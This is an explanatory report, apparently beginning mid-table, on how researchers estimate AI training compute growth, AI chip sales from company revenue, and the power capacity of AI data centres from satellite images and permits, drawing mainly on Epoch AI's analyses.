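| GPT-3 | Late May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 26.66 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 |

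To get the slope, we subtract the average date from each date and the average logarithm from each logarithm. We multiply the two differences for each model and add up the products, which gives 10.66. We then divide by the sum of the squared date differences, 16.47. The slope is 0.647 a year, so *g* = 10^0.647 ≈ 4.4. Five hand-picked models are far too few for a serious estimate, but the result falls within Epoch AI's interval of four to six.

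Solving *g*ᵗ = 2 for *t* and converting years to months gives the doubling time, 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. For the five models above, it is 5.6 months. Each end of an interval needs its own conversion. Fourfold growth means doubling every 6.0 months and sixfold growth every 4.6, so the upper end of the growth interval gives the lower end of the doubling-time interval.

### Testing whether the trend has changed

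Fitting a single straight line assumes that growth never sped up or slowed down. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends, a line that jumps, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. A more flexible line can always fit the data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rises as the fit worsens and as the number of adjustable quantities grows. It tried many possible dates for the bend or jump, rejected any that left fewer than ten models on one side, and kept the date with the lowest score.

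For notable models, the straight line scored 1,352 and the bent line 1,358 (lower is better), so there was no good reason to add a bend. For frontier models, the bend improved the score from 222 to 202, which is strong evidence of a change. The best-fitting date for the bend was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and growth was 4.2-fold a year afterward. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so developers could catch up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

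That result leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs whose developers used most of the compute to simulate games. Both used far more compute than the other models of 2017, just before the break. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, lowering the later rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since they are unlike most models in the data, but a robust trend shouldn't depend this much on two programs.

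Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and other models depended on similar choices. It normally picked the line with the lowest BIC score. When two scores were within 2 points, it preferred the line that better predicted data left out of the fit, and if those results were also close, the simpler line. Using the BIC alone would have raised the growth rate for Chinese models from 2.9-fold to 3.5-fold a year and shortened the time they would need to reach the other models' level at that date from two years to about a year and a half. Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of a break, a minimum it calls somewhat arbitrary. Allowing five on one side would have lowered the growth rate for the other models from 4.8-fold to 4.4-fold a year.

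Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to get an interval for the growth rate. It draws models at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size, and then fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, it takes the range that contains the middle 90% of the growth rates. In the Chinese comparison, each round also repeated the search for a break in the trend, so the interval reflects uncertainty about when the trend changed.

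Epoch AI's rates from 2024 show how much depends on the sample and the period:

| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 |
| Frontier models, top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 |
| Frontier models, 2022 definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 (3.4–4.0) | 6.4 |
| Frontier models without the AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 |
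| Frontier models with the AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's main GPT models | Five models | 10.9 (4.0–62.6) | 3.5 |

The growth rate for notable language models since 2017 is high because they started out small compared with the largest models in other fields. They caught up around 2020, and the top ones then grew about as fast as the frontier as a whole. The rate for all notable models has changed little as the database has grown. It was 4.4-fold a year in the 2022 analysis and 4.1-fold in 2024, and Epoch AI again gave 4.4-fold in September 2025.

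### How errors in the estimates affect the rate

Suppose a growth rate is calculated from only two estimates, four years apart, and the later one is three times too high. The annual growth factor is the fourth root of the total growth, so the error multiplies it by 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32. A true rate of fivefold a year would come out as 6.6-fold, and the doubling time as 4.4 months instead of 5.2. The same error would triple the annual factor over one year but raise it by only 12% over ten. Calculating growth over a short period therefore requires much more accurate data than calculating it over a long one.

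An error in one model's compute estimate also changes a fitted growth rate more when the model is near the start or end of the period. If the true compute of Grok 4 were a third of the estimate, the growth rate from the five models above would fall from 4.4-fold to 3.9-fold. Dividing the estimate for GPT-3 by three would have a larger effect, raising the rate to 5.5-fold, because GPT-3 is the only early model. The same correction to GPT-4, which is near the middle, would change the rate by only 3%.

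Independent errors largely cancel out as the number of models grows. Suppose a sample has *N* models spread evenly over *T* years, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor *f* of the truth. The errors then have about a 90% chance of changing the annual factor by no more than:

*f* ^ (√12 / (*T* × √*N*))

For 40 models over five years, all with Epoch AI's best confidence grade (a factor of 3), this comes to 1.13. If all 40 had the worst of the three main grades (a factor of about 31), it would be 1.46. So a sample of very rough estimates can give a usable growth rate, provided the errors are independent.

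Errors shared by all the estimates don't cancel out. If every estimate is twice the true value, the growth rate stays the same, but the number of models above any threshold will be wrong. An error that grows over time does change the rate. Suppose the estimates were right in 2020 but had steadily drifted to half the true value by 2025 because they left out more and more post-training. True growth would be 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15 times the measured rate, or 5.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. Adding more models with the same flaw wouldn't help. The bootstrap can't detect this error because every resampled dataset contains it, so the published interval of four to six doesn't allow for it.

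Estimates from benchmark scores are especially likely to share errors, because they all depend on the curves Epoch AI fitted to one group of models. If newer models score higher with the same computing than that group did, the estimates of their computing will all be too high.

### Record-holders and missing models

Picking only the largest models tends to select overestimates, because a model can make the top five by being that large or by having too high an estimate. If estimates become less certain over the years, as they have with less disclosure, this bias grows and makes the trend line steeper.

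Missing models can bias the trend in either direction. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models with their own training run in 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure. The yearly number of notable models with a known figure has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI thinks is mostly due to incomplete coverage. Small models qualify as notable only after they gain citations or users, while the largest usually qualify at once, so recent notable models look larger than they will once the database is more complete. At the frontier, the missing models are mainly very large ones whose training details are secret, and their absence makes growth look slower.

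Training compute records also rise in steps. Epoch AI once calculated that, at fourfold growth a year, the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. No model in the dataset did so until February 2025, when Grok-3 reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have reached that level only in July 2025, so the frontier was behind the forecast at the end of 2024 but ahead of the trend a few weeks later.

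The fivefold figure is good evidence of how fast training compute grew from 2020 to 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2026. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest known. Either growth has slowed or developers haven't disclosed their larger runs. A single line fitted to everything since 2020 would barely change if growth had slowed in the past year. The fitted trend may also stop about a year before the date on the page. Epoch AI puts the rise in the trend since 2020 at roughly 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, that takes 5.7 years, or from the start of 2020 to late 2025.

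### Using the trend to forecast

Extrapolating a growth rate means assuming that its causes will continue. Frontier training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier compute grew 4.8-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6. It also calculates that if every run had lasted exactly one year, the compute that clusters could have delivered would have grown only 3.2-fold a year. Once developers stop lengthening their runs, overall growth would have to slow towards the lower rate unless clusters began to grow faster.

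Extrapolating from a few models can give a badly wrong estimate, as the GPT series shows. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but its pre-training took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that increasing compute a hundredfold every two years would require ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he considered unrealistic. He didn't expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

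Larger samples give better predictions, but with wide margins of error. Epoch AI tested this by making a prediction using only data from before GPT-3. Training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates predict that the largest model in December 2023 would use between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that month, is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range, though the top of the range is 15 times the bottom.

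In May 2025 Epoch AI used such trends to forecast how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It first projected the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest one much as it had been since 2010, drew a year's worth of models from that distribution, and counted those above the threshold. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and the count reaches ten by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The slow scenario gives 10 for the start of 2027 and 61 for 2030, while the fast scenario gives 80 and 528. Basing the distribution on models since 2017 instead of since 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

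*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a similar forecast, with a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 and a 95th percentile of 148. Its method also gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's data. This is not a fully independent test, because the forecast took the size of the largest 2024 model from the same database.

The model counts used to check these forecasts are also uncertain. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count them as two. Many models are also close to a threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that level but couldn't confidently rule out that they were above it, so the true number could have been as high as 55.

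The median forecast was that ten models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, but the known count so far is well below that. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two models with estimates above the threshold, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though the likely range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so it may not belong there. Grok 4 brought the total to three. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about a California law that uses the same threshold, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it. The forecast was extrapolated from models with a compute figure, so declining disclosure alone could have kept the known count below it, even if developers trained as many large models as it predicted. The same problem will affect the forecast of 30 for the start of 2027.

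## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold

Most companies that supply AI chips report their revenue to investors every quarter, so researchers can track the supply of computing power even when developers keep the training of their newest models secret. Epoch AI estimates sales of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power, so errors in the Nvidia figures affect the total most.

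### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them. To estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, Epoch AI allocates compute revenue among chip types using executives' comments to investors, then divides each type's revenue by an average price.

In its fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, for example, Nvidia mostly sold the H100 and H200, which belong to a generation of chips called Hopper.

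| Step | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | Reported by Nvidia | $102.3 billion |
| Hardware only | About 97% of compute revenue, the rest being software and cloud services | $99.2 billion |
| Minus the H20, a weaker chip for China | About 13% of sales | $12.9 billion |
| Minus Blackwell, the next generation | Reported by Nvidia for the final quarter | $11.0 billion |
| Hopper revenue | What remains | $75.3 billion |
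| Hopper chips | Divided by $28,200 each | 2.67 million |

The likely price range of $25,000 to $32,000 gives between 2.35 and 3.01 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for calendar 2024, which starts and ends a month earlier, also add up to 2.67 million. Epoch AI runs its model many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input, and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the results. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates about 791,000 Hopper chips, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

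Price is the least reliable input. In 2024, reported H100 prices ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some reports gave the price of a bare chip and others the price of a complete server divided by its number of chips. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than the chips alone. Nvidia sells only some of its chips in complete servers, and Epoch AI doesn't know the exact share, so it uses price ranges wide enough to cover the difference.

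The last step is to convert sales from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Nvidia earned its $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the fiscal quarter from November 2024 to January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that is about 295,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within a fiscal quarter, which puts two-thirds of these chips, or about 197,000, in the last quarter of 2024. The database lists 201,000. The true number was probably lower, because Blackwell had just launched and Nvidia would have sold more chips in January than in November.

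### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips the company had shipped through October, excluding those for China:

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |

The Hopper check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI considered Huang's figures when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. The Blackwell gap is too large for rounding to explain. Huang gave the number as 6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, and each Blackwell chip has two. The estimate of 2.54 million chips is equivalent to about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million.

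One possible cause is that the model assigns Hopper some revenue that came from Blackwell. Huang put total Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split implies about $126 billion. But Nvidia's comments about the split were fairly specific, which makes this error less likely. Even if it explained all 300,000 surplus Hopper chips, moving their revenue to Blackwell would add only about 195,000 Blackwell chips, or about two-fifths of the missing 460,000.

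The assumed Blackwell prices may also be too high. Epoch AI priced all the chips as if Nvidia had sold them in its GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine Blackwell chips with an ordinary processor. Blackwell chips sold separately are somewhat cheaper. The model's average price of about $39,000 would have to fall to about $33,000 to explain the whole gap. That is the bottom of the assumed range for the GB200 and well below the GB300's, which starts at $38,000. If the misplaced Hopper revenue explains part of the gap, lowering the average price by about 9% would explain the rest, so a combination of the two errors is more plausible than either alone.

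Later figures don't suggest that the gap has closed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips as of the fourth quarter of 2025. That total of 3.4 million includes two more months of sales than the original estimate of 2.54 million. Epoch AI's spending estimates for the quarter, $15.5 billion on GB200s and $32.0 billion on GB300s, imply that about 770,000 chips were sold in those two months. Adding them to the original estimate gives 3.3 million, so any upward revision was small.

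### Other designers

The evidence is different for each designer. This table ranks them by how well outsiders can establish the number of chips, starting with the strongest evidence:

| Designer | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | The total includes small chips for other uses |
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, with disclosed totals as a check | Average prices |
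| Amazon | One disclosed total for its Trainium2 chip | Little information on timing or on other chips |
| Google | Its supplier's revenue and an estimated price | The supplier's profit margin and the mix of chips |
| AMD | Revenue reported together with other products | The share that comes from AI chips |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | No company figure to check them against |

Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. To estimate how many were data centre chips, Epoch AI subtracts the small chips made for other devices, which brought in 3.39 million yuan. At an estimated 471 yuan each, about 7,200 small chips were sold, leaving about 110,000 data centre chips. If the small chips sold for half that price, the estimate would fall only to 103,000. The estimate of 25,000 for 2024 is less certain because Epoch AI used Cambricon's total chip production that year as the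 number of data centre chips sold, though outside estimates are similar.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon is the clearest example of one that turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and wrote in its database notes that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed that "1.4 million chips" had "landed". The estimate relied on data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. Two of them held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was. Its published assumptions put the share between 42% and 77%, which gives a central estimate of 1.9 million chips and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the count for the two sites is right, the true share was about 74%, near the top of the assumed range.

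Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip and networking revenue in 2025, of which custom chips made up around 65%, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that. To find the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts and then adds Broadcom's profit:

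price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so with a 60% margin it would sell for $12,500. The margin could plausibly be between 50% and 65%, which puts the price between $10,000 and $14,300. The same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. The mix of chips is also uncertain, because older TPU versions cost as little as $2,300 and Google doesn't publish how many of each it buys. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate the mix.

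Estimating AMD's sales requires a similar guess, because the company reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from its other data centre processors. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of that combined revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

Huawei's sales are the hardest to check. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips, the research firm Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 for all Ascend chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI estimated about 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B, relying mainly on SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the year is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. This looks too narrow, since Bernstein's figures for the two chips add up to only about 390,000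 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI leaves out chips from smaller designers such as Intel and Cerebras, and those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because it judges that any larger seller would have attracted more attention.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Counting chips alone would miss part of the recent growth in the computing power of Google's TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The computing power of the average TPU shipped rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents.

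The conversion compares peak 8-bit speeds, so the A100, at 624 × 10¹² operations per second, counts as 0.32 of an H100. Using 16-bit speeds usually gives the same ratio, because most chips run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 seems to be an exception. Its reported speeds are 512 × 10¹² in 8-bit and 345 × 10¹² in 16-bit, so it counts as 0.26 of an H100 using 8-bit speeds and 0.35 using 16-bit speeds. For Huawei's 910C, Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit speed.

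The conversion to H100-equivalents doesn't account for memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100-equivalent, so a chart in that unit doesn't show the increase in memory as shipments shifted from the H100 to the H200. Nvidia reports sales of the two chips together, so Epoch AI estimated the mix from news reports and company statements. These suggest that the H200's share of Hopper shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in early 2025.

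Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of memory, than on peak FLOP/s. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one, which often leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. Serving several users together reduces the idle time, but bandwidth often remains the tighter limit. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so it can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth of their computing power.

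### Sold, installed, working, owned and used

Epoch AI tries to count chips when the seller delivers them, which is weeks after they are made. In its data on chip components, it assumes that a chip's silicon was finished about ten weeks before the sale and that memory and packaging were added about eight weeks before. Some chips stay unsold for much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. Making them used silicon, memory and packaging capacity, but they don't belong in a count of sales.

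Component supply also limits how much the estimates could understate sales. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025. If that is right, there was only enough memory for about 11% more chips. The calculation relies on the estimated chip sales, though, so it can't show that those estimates are right. The estimate of memory supply is also uncertain, because Epoch AI pieces it together from manufacturers' revenue and market shares.

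Chips may be delivered before the building, power or cooling needed to install them is ready. Company statements can be vague about whether chips are in use. Amazon, for example, described chips as "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were running. Estimates for individual data centres are better evidence of when chips begin operating.

Epoch AI's total includes chips that have since failed or become too expensive to run. So far this makes little difference. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold through 2025, of which about 1.6 million were sold in 2022 and 2023. Even if every chip from those two years had been scrapped, the total would be about 9% too high. The error would grow if sales slowed, because old chips would then make up more of the stock.

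Most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon and Google rent much of theirs to other companies, including Anthropic, so adding the computing that Anthropic uses to the computing that Amazon owns would count some chips twice. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the total sold.

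### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales of computing power had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. It estimates that the total stock grew somewhat faster, tripling in 2025. The computing power added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024.

These two figures also imply that chips sold before 2024 made up less than 9% of the stock at the end of 2025. If 1 unit was added in 2024, then 2.7 units were added in 2025. For the stock to triple, it must have grown from 1.35 units to 4.05 during 2025, which leaves only 0.35 units from before 2024. If sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth would gradually approach 2.5-fold.

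Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Both figures count all chips sold to date, but for the higher one Li rated each chip using an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By these estimates, a given amount of peak computing power could do about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier.

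The improvement came largely from newer chips. As an agent works, it builds up a long record that takes up memory and has to be reread. Nvidia's newest systems have more memory per chip and connect 72 chips closely enough to run one large model together. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. That figure is the seller's best case for one model at one required response speed, and it measures agents per megawatt, not per chip. Growth for the whole stock of chips is much lower because many of them are older.

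The 2.6-fold figure is the better guide to how large a training run the world's chips could support. The 4.6-fold figure is more relevant to how many agents they could run, but it depends on the index and the type of work assumed. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Agent capacity would keep outpacing FLOP/s by as much only if new chips kept improving in memory and communication faster than in peak speed.

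## Measuring data centres and their electricity use

Sales figures give a world total for AI chips, but they don't show where the chips are or whether they have electricity. To find out, researchers study data centres one at a time. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run chips specialised for AI. In late November 2026, its data covered 96 of them, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW), meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW. Most of these figures are estimates from satellite images and public records.

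### Finding a site and identifying its equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps for several sites, including Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Abilene was easy to find because it was already in an older Epoch AI database of GPU clusters. Other sites take more searching. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

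From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators along its side, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A missing substation is weak evidence against a building being a data centre, because operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may put the substation indoors.

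Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to date land clearing and roof construction, but too coarse to count fans. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A sharp image of the Abilene data centre showed rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified as air-cooled chillers.

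Local permits provide some details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to peak demand. This guide is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, because some have far less backup than they would need to run at full load. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned, though plans can change after filing.

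Company statements are the other main source. Crusoe, a data centre developer, gave Abilene's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Such statements need checking. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. The study supports the use of satellite images, but it isn't an outside audit of Epoch AI's estimates because its author had worked on Epoch AI's data centre project.

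### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

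total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity, and it tends to be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

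One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat an hour, or 4,396 watts:

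144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by 0.6%. Using the ordinary refrigeration ton of 12,000 BTU an hour by mistake would give only 169 MW. The convention used here also assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. The permit therefore confirms the size of the equipment but not how much heat it removes on a given day.

The 210.5 MW figure is cooling capacity, which lies between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power must be between about 175 and 210 MW.

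For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power. Some were direct reports and others came from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, well below the midpoint of the range, because it judged that figure the most trustworthy and consistent.

### From power to chips

If the number of chips is known, it gives a more trustworthy estimate of IT power than the cooling equipment does:

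IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes a share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. More often, Epoch AI knows the power and works backwards to estimate the number of chips. It infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time and assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold.

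At a peak PUE of 1.4, for example, a 147 MW building at Abilene has about 105 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates the chips in its GB200 systems at about 1,200 watts each. The rest of the server and other IT equipment raise this by a factor of about 1.74, to 2,090 watts per chip. The building therefore has enough IT power for about 50,000 of these chips.

How much computing a data centre gets from each megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip it uses. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most IT power of any known AI data centre, at 1,037 MW, but its chips amount to only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Applying Abilene's ratio of computing to power to New Carlisle would overestimate New Carlisle's computing capacity by 57%.

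### How accurate the site estimates are

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained a site's true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as an IT power figure based on the number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI had used the reference data to tune the model, so this was not a fully independent test. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's capacity could be from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

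Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. New Carlisle's estimate is only 10% higher than the 946 MW for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. That made the error easy to catch, but one that produced a plausible number might have gone unnoticed. The cooling model also can't handle Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed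 more densely.

Construction dates are another source of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power between January and July 2026. By late November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW, and Abilene was near or above it. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI had called borderline, had 636 MW of IT power, which would make only 954 MW in total even with a 50% overhead. Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 473 MW, so it also seems to have missed its date, unless the database now splits its buildings into several entries.

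### The sites that are missing

Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total comes from estimated chip sales. Some capacity is missing because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones. It may never find some of the many sites below 100 MW, which could together have a lot of computing capacity.

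Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world total, and had 86 sites and 44% by September 2026. Growth in the combined power of all sites from one release to the next would therefore mostly reflect Epoch AI adding sites. To measure actual growth, an analyst can instead follow the same sites back through time or track the largest one. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the record sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year.

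Dividing 15.1 GW by 46% gives a rough world total of 33 GW of IT power for AI, or 19 to 50 GW across the interval. The true figure may be higher, because the missing sites probably have more old chips, which need more power for the same amount of computing.

### Power capacity and energy use

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 96 sites, with 19.6 GW of facility capacity, would use 172 TWh a year at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which lowers the total to 103–137 TWh. Actual use in 2026 was lower still because some of the capacity opened during the year.

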